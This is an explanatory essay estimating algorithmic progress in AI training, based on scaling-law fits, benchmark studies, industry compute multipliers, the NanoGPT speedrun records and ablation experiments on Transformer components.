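Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is a floor that no amount of either can lower, and the other letters are constants. To bring in algorithmic progress, they replaced *N* and *D* with effective amounts that grow with the publication year *Y*, counted from a reference year *Y*₀:

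effective *N* = *N* × exp(*g*_N × (*Y* − *Y*₀))

effective *D* = *D* × exp(*g*_D × (*Y* − *Y*₀)).

A model published later therefore behaves as if it were larger and had more data. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so effective compute grows at *g*_N + *g*_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(*g*_N + *g*_D) years. The fitted halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute requirement fell 2.7-fold per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, gives a similar range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

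Ho and colleagues chose this version of the formula from about 90 by repeatedly fitting each version with one model left out and checking how well it predicted that model. They also used no more than three models from any one paper, so that a few prolific teams would not dominate. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Using updated data, Epoch AI later widened the main interval as well, to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, with the same central estimate of about 3-fold.

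The paper's best-known number is a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. The figure is also very sensitive to how quickly the required compute halves. Halving every 7.5 months for nine years gives a 22,000-fold gain, while halving every 8.4 months gives 7,400-fold. The ends of the 95% interval for the halving time give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

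The estimated 22,000-fold gain coincided with a roughly million-fold increase in training compute. Together they would have increased effective compute 22-billion-fold, with training compute supplying 58% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. In a separate calculation that averages each factor's contribution to lower loss, compute and data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for the rest.

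### The assumption of steady growth

The date enters this formula only through the two exponentials, so effective parameters and effective data each grow by a constant factor every year. Fitting the formula to past models determines the size of these factors, but the estimated growth would be steady even if actual progress had been uneven.

A fitted growth rate can hide a single large jump. Suppose efficiency in a field jumps 1,000-fold halfway through a ten-year record and never changes otherwise. If the models are spread evenly over the ten years, the best straight line through the logarithm of efficiency corresponds to growth of 2.8-fold a year and accounts for 75% of the variance. Someone who saw only the fitted rate would wrongly infer steady progress. The rate would also be too high, because a 1,000-fold gain over ten years averages 2-fold a year.

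Ho and colleagues' formula accounts for 91% of the variance in the loss of models left out of the fit. Model size, data and the choice of test text explain much of that variance, so the figure is not evidence of steady progress. Versions of the formula in which the exponents α and β change over time account for 88% to 91%. It is therefore hard to tell from these data whether algorithmic progress steadily multiplied effective compute or gradually changed how much each extra unit of compute helps.

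Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace by letting the rate of progress differ before and after the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was large only for 2017. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced that year, but moving the cutoff to 2018 removed most of the difference. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and warn that their test could easily miss a smaller one.

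A step can appear in such a formula if someone adds it by hand. Ho and colleagues added a constant that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same proportion, and fitting it to 103 Transformers and 127 other models gave a reduction of 4.6%. In their fit, compute lowers loss so slowly that an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute to match that reduction. That is about two years of average progress, but the 95% interval, from 3.3 to 45.7 times, corresponds to just over one year to almost four. Hernandez and Brown had found that a 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 model for the same performance on English–French translation, though their comparison includes three years of other improvements.

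Ho and colleagues' main formula also leaves out improvements whose benefit depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the Transformer is one of these. If so, the estimated rate of progress from new algorithms may partly reflect the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales.

### Selection bias

The formula also gives all developers the same efficiency in any one year. In practice, some have better methods than others, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines how this affects the estimate.

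If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes all of the gain to data. It therefore overstates the value of data and understates algorithmic progress. The error is reversed if developers with good methods use less data because they can lead the market without more. Whitfill considers both cases plausible.

The bias could be large. Whitfill simulated a world with true progress of 45% a year, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. The estimated progress was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated developers differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

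Whitfill also found a hint that Ho and colleagues' fit overstates the rate of progress. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit. The estimated rate has β in its denominator, so on a first pass it is too high by a factor of about nine. The compute requirement would then halve every six years instead of every eight months. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, has called this a potentially devastating rebuttal.

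A correction that large is probably unwarranted, because the two exponents come from different formulas. The formula used for the experiments includes the floor *E*, while Ho and colleagues' preferred version omits it. If more data can remove only a tenth of the total loss, an exponent of 0.37 in a formula with the floor appears as 0.037 in one without it. The effect of the date shrinks in the same proportion, so the estimated rate of progress doesn't change. Ho and colleagues report that including the floor makes little practical difference to their doubling times. Whitfill accepts that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

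Collecting more models of the same kind would not remove the possible bias. Whitfill recommends experiments, or data from cases where a developer's compute use changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods.

### Estimates from newer models

Later studies measure performance with benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. A benchmark is useful for only a few years before most new models score near the top. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, where a model's expected score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed that

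capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *b* represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Compute and methods usually improve together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers therefore estimated *k* within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

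Small errors in *k* greatly change the estimated yearly gain because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. Each family has only four models. Including the statistical uncertainty within families widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures performance differently, by how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. It estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

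The highest estimates are for *catch-up*, or how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgment of each line's reliability gave 57-fold. The lines ranged from 2-fold, based on two models released five weeks apart, to 30,000-fold, based on six models released within seven months.

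Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44. Shah then withdrew the objection. Shah still thinks the wide range of slopes makes the method unreliable, but agrees that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

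In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed these studies for Epoch AI's newsletter and estimated, as a best guess, that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho called the evidence shoddy and said the guess was liable to change from day to day. One comparison in the review implies a smaller gain, of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

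*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four sources into a newer, still lower estimate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It gives half the weight to a study of the compute needed to run a trained model, because its analysis needs that quantity. It divides the rest equally among the 2022 estimate for images, the 2024 estimate for language models and an experimental estimate of 1.09-fold that leaves out scale-dependent gains. The result is lower than Ho's guess mainly because it measures a different quantity, and it is not evidence that progress slowed during 2026.

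| Source | Performance measure or scope | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, fixed accuracy | 1.7 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification, fitted formula | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks | 3.5 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
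| Scher | Catch-up on ten benchmarks | 16 or 57 | 2–30,000 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Overall guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, half from running costs | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Some are 95% intervals, Ho's is an 80% interval, and Scher's is the spread between score levels.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from how performance is measured. Loss on a collection of Wikipedia articles measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Benchmark scores also improve when developers add training data that resembles the test questions or further train the model to reason step by step. Ho notes that 10-fold progress a year would mean a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose designs are not very different. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain, which would make "algorithmic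 progress" a misleading name for it.

Catch-up can also be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can learn from a model that already exists. In *distillation*, they train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model's compute would show a gain of more than 30-fold. But distillation requires an existing larger model, so it can't produce the same saving at the frontier. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate where they could identify them. Scher included them, which is reasonable for a forecast of how quickly competitors will catch up.

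Tracking the record for least compute is also more sensitive to underestimates than to overestimates. A model whose compute estimate is ten times too low probably sets a record, while an estimate ten times too high usually has no effect. Scher first got rates as high as 200-fold, then found and corrected some errors of this kind in Epoch AI's database.

None of these training estimates includes the compute a model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models generate long chains of text before they answer, so they reach a given score with less training compute but use more compute per answer. Scher considers this extra compute small enough to ignore for most purposes. Shah disagrees, at least for economically useful tasks at the limit of what models can do. If Shah is right, recent training estimates overstate how much the compute needed for a given performance has fallen.

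### Multipliers inside AI companies

Developers can observe individual improvements that outsiders see only in combination. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier AI company regularly finds improvements he calls *compute multipliers*. A multiplier of 2 lets a developer spend $5 million to reach a score that used to cost $10 million. Multipliers of about 1.2 are frequent, those of about 2 are occasional, and those of about 10 are rare. Amodei guessed that progress had sped up to about 4-fold a year, from the 1.68-fold a year that Hernandez and Brown's work implied in 2020.

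Amodei directly describes steps of very unequal size, but he doesn't say how often each size occurs, and different mixtures could produce 4-fold annual growth. One possible mixture is four multipliers of 1.2 and one of 2 every year. Another is one tenfold multiplier every four years, with four or five multipliers of 1.2 every year. In the second mixture, the rare large steps account for 42% of the logarithmic growth. In the random-step model, one standard deviation of uncertainty in a four-year forecast is a factor of about 5 for the first mixture and about 11 for the second.

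Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts the total. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) points out that 4-fold progress each year would multiply to about 16,000-fold over the seven years or so that Amodei had worked on such models. Byrnes suspects that many of the multipliers are optimizations for particular hardware, such as keeping chips busier or using shorter number formats. An optimized program might run 20 times as fast as a crude first version, but developers can't repeat that gain every few years because such optimizations have limits.

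Byrnes also argues that Amodei's figure probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, the larger network lowers utilization from 60% to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. They might count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement. Multiplying that by the doubling of hardware gives 3, but the company has only twice its original computing power. The same problem arises when a new chip supports shorter numbers, if engineers count the work of adapting their software to it as algorithmic progress.

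The argument about ceilings is sound and fits Epoch AI's estimate that utilization rose only about 1.1-fold a year. The total of 16,000 is less fair to Amodei, who gave 4-fold as the current rate and said that progress had probably sped up. If the growth rate rose steadily from 1.68-fold in 2020 to 4-fold in 2025, the five-year gain would be about 120-fold, compared with 1,000-fold at a constant 4-fold rate. Byrnes considered this reading but rejected it, believing that Amodei must have meant at least 3,000-fold over the whole seven years. Amodei's text leaves this unclear, partly because the older figure excludes engineering efficiency and hardware.

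Double counting is a problem for Amodei's multipliers because they measure savings in money. It doesn't affect Ho and colleagues' 2.7-fold estimate, which they derived from model size and data. Higher utilization and numbers with fewer bits make a machine perform operations faster, but they don't reduce the number of operations in a training run.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and a later correction to how developers choose model size, have raised efficiency less than 10-fold in total, or around 30% a year. The estimate excludes better data, longer inputs and new kinds of training. Byrnes has never trained a large language model and presents the estimate as an outsider's impression.

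### Recovering individual steps

The difference between two successive record holders often isn't a step. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in Scher's data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. As Scher acknowledges, nobody discovered a tenfold improvement that week. The two companies had been using different methods all along, and the release dates made the difference look like sudden progress. Similarly, a month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as one month's progress would imply a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

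The data are too imprecise to show small steps. Even the better estimates of training compute for closed models can be wrong by a factor of 3, so an outsider can't detect a 1.2-fold improvement by comparing two models. Averaging over many models reduces the error, but it also combines the effects of all the improvements those models share.

Large steps are easier to find if researchers know where to look. Besides the Transformer, the clearest case is reasoning training, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes as an equally big improvement on some benchmarks. Ho estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. But even a major change is hard to identify from the trend alone. When Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their 2025 capability scores, they found that the growth rate had almost doubled from April 2024, several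 months before the first reasoning models. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure still detected one 38% of the time.

If the 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023 is right and the Transformer contributed 7.2-fold, other improvements contributed about 3,000-fold. They could have been 44 steps of 1.2-fold each, 12 steps of 2-fold, or three or four steps of 10-fold. A formula with a constant growth rate can fit all three histories.

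## Step-by-step records of improvement on a fixed task

Researchers need a dated log of single improvements on the same task to tell such histories apart. The NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that Keller Jordan started in 2024, provides one. Contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Because the hardware and the target stay the same, dividing the old record time by the new one gives the step size. The dates of the records give the time between steps.

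The records start with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in 45 minutes. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) lists 41 records, counting Karpathy's program as the first. The 41st, from October 2025, took 2.345 minutes. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by March 2026, the last at 1.43 minutes. A contributor called djdumpling (2026) reports a time of 81.2 seconds in May in *modded nanoGPT WR*. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which made training 35 times as fast as with Karpathy's program.

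### Step sizes and waiting times

The first 41 records give 40 steps. The median step made training 3.4% faster, but the largest were much bigger.

| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes | Factor | Share of log total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | October 2024 | Four changes to the network | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 | 13% |
| 2 | June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 | 12% |
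| 12 | November 2024 | Longer inputs with a faster attention library | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 | 12% |
| 9 | November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, other tuning | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 | 9% |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 | 8% |

Together, these five steps made training five times as fast. Measured on a log scale, they account for 54% of the speedup up to October 2025, or 45% if the record is extended to June 2026. All five were among the first twelve records.

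Steps later became much smaller, but they did not become rarer.

| Records | Period | Total factor | Average step | Average gap | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 21 | May 2024 to January 2025 | 15.3 | 1.146 | 12 days | 60 |
| 22 to 41 | January to October 2025 | 1.29 | 1.013 | 14 days | 1.4 |
| 42 to 77 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 1.64 | 1.014 | about 4 days | 3 to 4 |
| After 77 | March to June 2026 | 1.11 | – | – | about 1.5 |

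The average log step fell by a factor of 11 between the first twenty steps and the next twenty. The average gap between records hardly changed, and the median gap fell from six days to four. Progress sped up again in late 2025 because records came more often, while the steps stayed about as small as before. Neither the step size nor the growth rate of the speedrun was constant.

In the random-step model, such unequal steps make the total over 40 steps as uncertain as a total over 14 equal ones. Most of that inequality comes from the decline in step size over time. Steps at any one stage of the competition were fairly similar in size, since the same calculation gives 12 equal steps for the first twenty and 13 for the next twenty.

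### Bundles and measurement errors

A record can combine several improvements. Record 5, the largest, combined four changes. If they had been recorded separately and had contributed equally, the log would contain four 1.10-fold steps instead of one 1.47-fold step.

The speedrun's second track shows how much this matters. It uses a model with 350 million parameters, compared with 124 million on the main track, and a lower target loss of 2.92. Karpathy's program took 5.8 hours to reach that target. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the main track's recipe and reached it in 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold gain in one record. Six more records by late April added only another 1.2-fold. Jordan's record accounts for 93% of the total speedup, measured on a log scale, although it combined many small improvements from the main track.

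Very small steps are also hard to separate from changes in measurement. New timing rules and a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that contributors use, made record 21 2.8% slower without any change to its method. That is more than 18 of the next 20 steps gained. (The calculations above compare record 22 with the slower time.)

Records that change the method must include enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The organizers waived this test for records that changed only the code. They later learned that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had missed the target with an average loss of 3.281. Jordan let them stand, believing that an unrelated adjustment to the program was the cause.

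An excess of 0.001 in the loss is equivalent to about 0.5% of the training time, slightly more than record 23 or record 24 saved. This estimate is based on a change by djdumpling, who shortened training from 1,440 updates of the model to 1,410, cutting the time by 2% and raising the loss by 0.004. Errors of this size barely affect the long-run trend, but they make a count of its smallest steps unreliable.

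### Borrowed and new ideas

METR used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help classify all 77 records by the source of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas that contributors had substantially adapted sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented during the competition by a further 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, inventions accounted for about 14% of the gain.

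Among the first 20 records, METR counts only Muon as an invention. Muon is an *optimizer*, the procedure that sets how a model's parameters change after each batch of text. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Inventions make up a third of the later records. The early growth was therefore steep mostly because contributors could quickly add known methods that the program lacked. The supply of such methods was limited, which helps explain why the steps shrank.

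METR also judged how difficult each idea was. Shallow and moderately difficult changes accounted for a factor of 21 in the 31-fold gain, and deep ideas and breakthroughs for a further factor of about 1.5. Record 12, one of the three largest steps, consisted mainly of switching to a newly released library. Building the library took sophisticated work, but its developers did it outside the competition, so it does not appear in the log.

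The growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.6-fold a year. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, instead counts from the original GPT-2 in 2019 and gets 1.6-fold a year in FLOP efficiency. The slower rate is a better guide to how fast new methods appear, because many of the methods contributors borrowed in 2024 were years old. It also nearly matches the 1.58-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models in laboratory experiments. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close. But for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments 2.9-fold.

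### Better algorithms and faster code

Because the speedrun measures time, contributors can set a record by improving the training method or by making the same operations run faster. Most of the gain came from needing less training text. Karpathy's program processed 10 billion tokens, or word fragments, and the October 2025 program needed 0.73 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction. The time fell 19-fold, and the remaining factor of 1.4 came from less computation per token and faster execution.

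Gundlach had AI tools estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that faster execution contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition. The record descriptions suggest a larger contribution. Ten of the first 40 steps consist entirely of changes to code, libraries or number formats, and together they account for a 1.43-fold improvement, or 12% of the logarithmic gain. If record 12 also counts as a code improvement, the share is 24%.

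These numbers can both be roughly right, because some code improvements only recover speed lost to an earlier change. Muon, for example, adds work to every update. Three records later, Jordan spread that work across the eight chips, which made training 1.16 times as fast. Gundlach's estimate covers the net effect, while the record descriptions include each recovery as a gain.

Engineering changes account for a larger share of the savings in a breakdown of individual changes from mid-2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists rough time savings for 16 changes. Ten changes to the model or its training saved 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved 9 seconds. Even with bundled changes counted separately, the median saving was 1.5 seconds, about 1% of the training time, and individual savings ranged from half a second to 4 seconds.

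### How contributors set a late record

The May 2026 record shows why later steps are small. djdumpling and two classmates at Yale tried a couple of dozen ideas, and most made training slower or less accurate. About a third failed in their first run. The official log records only successes, so it omits these failures.

Some ideas failed because the program already had their benefits. For example, the students let the model adjust how sharply each attention head (a part of the network that picks out relevant earlier words) focuses on those words. Within 200 updates, every head had returned to about its original setting, because other parts of the program already controlled that sharpness. An improvement that would have helped Karpathy's program can therefore add nothing to a later one, so gains measured separately don't always multiply.

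Other ideas were unsuited to such a short run. Several optimizers keep slow-moving averages that need more than 1,500 updates to become useful, and the whole run has fewer. These optimizers may still help in longer runs.

The successful idea removes redundant information from the output of attention heads. That output partly repeats information the network already has about the current word, so the students subtracted an adjustable share of the repetition. This lowered the loss enough for them to skip 30 updates, which saved 1.64 seconds on their machine. The extra arithmetic took about 1.09 seconds, so the net saving was 0.55 seconds, or 0.7%. The students think that additions like this one have an advantage over replacements, because a replacement has to beat a component that contributors have tuned for months.

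### The cost of matching GPT-2

The speedrun doesn't let contributors change the training data, but nanochat, another of Karpathy's projects, does. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the aim is to beat the largest version of GPT-2 (1.6 billion parameters) on CORE, an average of 22 tests, again with eight H100s. OpenAI trained that model in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which took a week and cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy reached a higher score in 3.04 hours for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

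In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold gain might break down.

| Source | Factor | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimized code | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Total | 600 | 100% |

Byrnes offers this as a plausibility check and did not measure the factors. For the hardware factor, Byrnes assumes that performance per dollar grew by 30% a year. Gundlach estimates a larger gain, about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024, but uses a top speed for the H100 that is possible only if the chip can skip half the multiplications. At the usual training speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, Gundlach's prices give a 5.5-fold gain, close to Byrnes's figure.

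The factor for data is harder to check. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat used a much more carefully filtered collection of educational text. Gundlach estimates that better text accounts for a 2-fold to 4-fold gain over the period if the amount of text stays the same. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, and later developers gained more by avoiding that repetition and choosing a better amount of text for each model size. Byrnes's factor of 8 is plausible only if it includes these improvements, which one could equally call algorithmic.

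The comparison is already out of date. After Karpathy's first entry, nanochat lists two more from early February 2026, at 2.91 and 2.76 hours, which are gains of 4% and 5%. By 14 March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a service that summarizes code projects. At the same hourly price, that run would have cost about $40, making the total cost reduction since 2019 about 1,100-fold, or 2.7-fold a year.

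Three records cut the time from 2.76 to 1.65 hours, a combined factor of 1.67. One switched the dataset to Nvidia's ClimbMix, and the other two came from automated searches for improvements. If most of the gain came from ClimbMix, data now accounts for a larger share of the total than in Byrnes's breakdown. A faster run on CORE doesn't prove that ClimbMix is better in general, since it may only resemble the test questions more closely.

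### Larger models and the remaining room

To test whether the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models, Jordan scaled the October 2024 program up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2 of that size on a reasoning test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program, a 2.5-fold saving. On the small model, the same program was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's, so about 70% of the gain, measured on a log scale, remained after a 12-fold increase in model size. Jordan expects some of the methods to stop working at larger scales, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

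Gundlach found no method in the speedrun whose benefit clearly grows with scale. Contributors have little reason to look for one, because a method that helps only large models can't set a record on a small one. The log is therefore good evidence about ordinary refinements but not about scale-dependent improvements.

Progress on the speedrun must also slow eventually. By Amdahl's law, parts of a run that better methods don't shorten, such as loading data, limit the total speedup. Nobody has calculated the minimum run time. Gundlach thinks contributors could still cut the necessary computation by several orders of magnitude if the rules allowed larger changes to the network.

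### Older records from other software

Software that solves optimization problems has a much longer history. A linear program might be to find the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. In a mixed-integer program, some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send, which usually makes the problem much harder.

*Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold, Pedersen and colleagues, 2022) compares old and new solvers. Better algorithms had made them about 9 times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs, while hardware had become about 20 times as fast. Over twenty years, these gains work out at roughly 12%, 22% and 16% a year. Koch and colleagues warn that the figures for algorithms are too low, because the old programs could not solve many problems that now take seconds, and those problems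 have no speed ratio to include in the average.

Robert Bixby, who developed the commercial solver CPLEX, compared its successive versions in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). On mixed-integer programs, the software became about 29,000 times as fast between 1991 and 2007, not counting gains from faster computers. The largest step was a release in the late 1990s that made it nearly ten times as fast, which was 22% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For that release, the developers had added many methods that mathematicians had published over the previous decades, so the step drew on existing ideas, as the largest step in the early speedrun did.

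Progress also varies greatly from one problem to another. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), the survey that MIT described, Sherry and Thompson found that about half of the 113 algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to change what people could use them for. The 43% that matched or beat Moore's law did so on problems with a billion inputs; with a million inputs, the share was 30%. As with matrix multiplication, the same new algorithm gives a larger gain on larger problems. Replacing *n*² operations with *n* log *n*, with logarithms in base 2, cuts the number of operations about 100-fold for a thousand inputs and 50,000-fold for a million.

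Programming contests are the closest parallel to the speedrun. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) covers 14 years of contests in which entrants could see and copy one another's code. Most progress came through "tweaks", entries that closely resembled the current best one. Successful tweaks outnumbered successful "leaps" to very different code by 16 to 1, and the results of leaps varied much more. Open code makes tweaking easy because anyone can start from the current best entry. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so they may repeat one another's small improvements, and the industry's mix of step sizes could differ from that of an open contest.

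## Controlled experiments on training algorithms

Speedrun contributors add each change to the current record holder's program, and everyone trains a model of the same size. In a controlled experiment, researchers can also remove one change at a time, test several together and repeat the comparison with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues did this for language models to find out which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for the years up to 2023.

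The oldest design in their experiments is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer uses attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and gives more weight to the relevant ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts require a lot of computation. But during training, a Transformer can process all of a text's tokens at once, while an LSTM must process them in order.

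### Removing one change at a time

In an *ablation*, researchers remove one component of a system, or replace it with an older version, and measure the effect. Gundlach and colleagues began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters with all the current components. They reverted one component at a time, retuned the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and retrained the model. They calculated each component's compute-equivalent gain at a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

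| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer, which keeps signals at a steady size | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the size of each parameter's update | SGD, an optimizer without this adjustment | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
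| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization formula | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Current learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubles efficiency by itself. The original Transformer differed from current ones in both the position and the formula of its normalization, and changing both about doubles efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, the largest gain in the table is more than ten times the smallest.

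Even a well-defined change can produce gains of different sizes. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier test that found a gain of 1.1 to 1.3. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.7 from published results, then measured 1.87 in one model and 1.35 in a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to depend on text length.

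### Gains that fail to multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once: the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. The separate gains from these changes multiplied to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. When they included the step from the LSTM to the Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

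The second comparison adds little to the first. If the modern Transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM and 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, the Retro Transformer is about 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying 5.9 by 3.55 gives about 21, so the shortfall in the first comparison accounts for almost all of the gap between 7.9 and 21.7.

The size of that shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to models of several sizes. In comparisons of individual training runs, the modern Transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, the four changes together deliver 78% of the predicted gain in these comparisons and 23% on the fitted curves.

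Shrink factors multiply because each shrink reduces a component by the same proportion, whatever its size was before. But changes to a training algorithm all act on one process. Some work only in combination, and others duplicate each other's effects.

Ablations, which remove one component at a time, overstate the total gain when components depend on each other and understate it when they overlap. Suppose two new components halve the compute needed, but only when used together. Removing either one doubles the requirement, so each ablation gives a gain of 2, and multiplying the two gains predicts a total of 4. But removing both also only doubles the requirement, so the true gain is 2. If instead either component could halve the compute on its own, and using both gave no further saving, removing one would change nothing. The ablations would then predict no gain, although the true gain would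 still be 2.

The results of Gundlach and colleagues fit the first case, which they compare to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T. The optimizer Adam is an example of such dependence, since it helps Transformers, while the best LSTMs mostly used other optimizers. The Yale students on the speedrun encountered the second case when they added an adjustment that other parts of the program already made.

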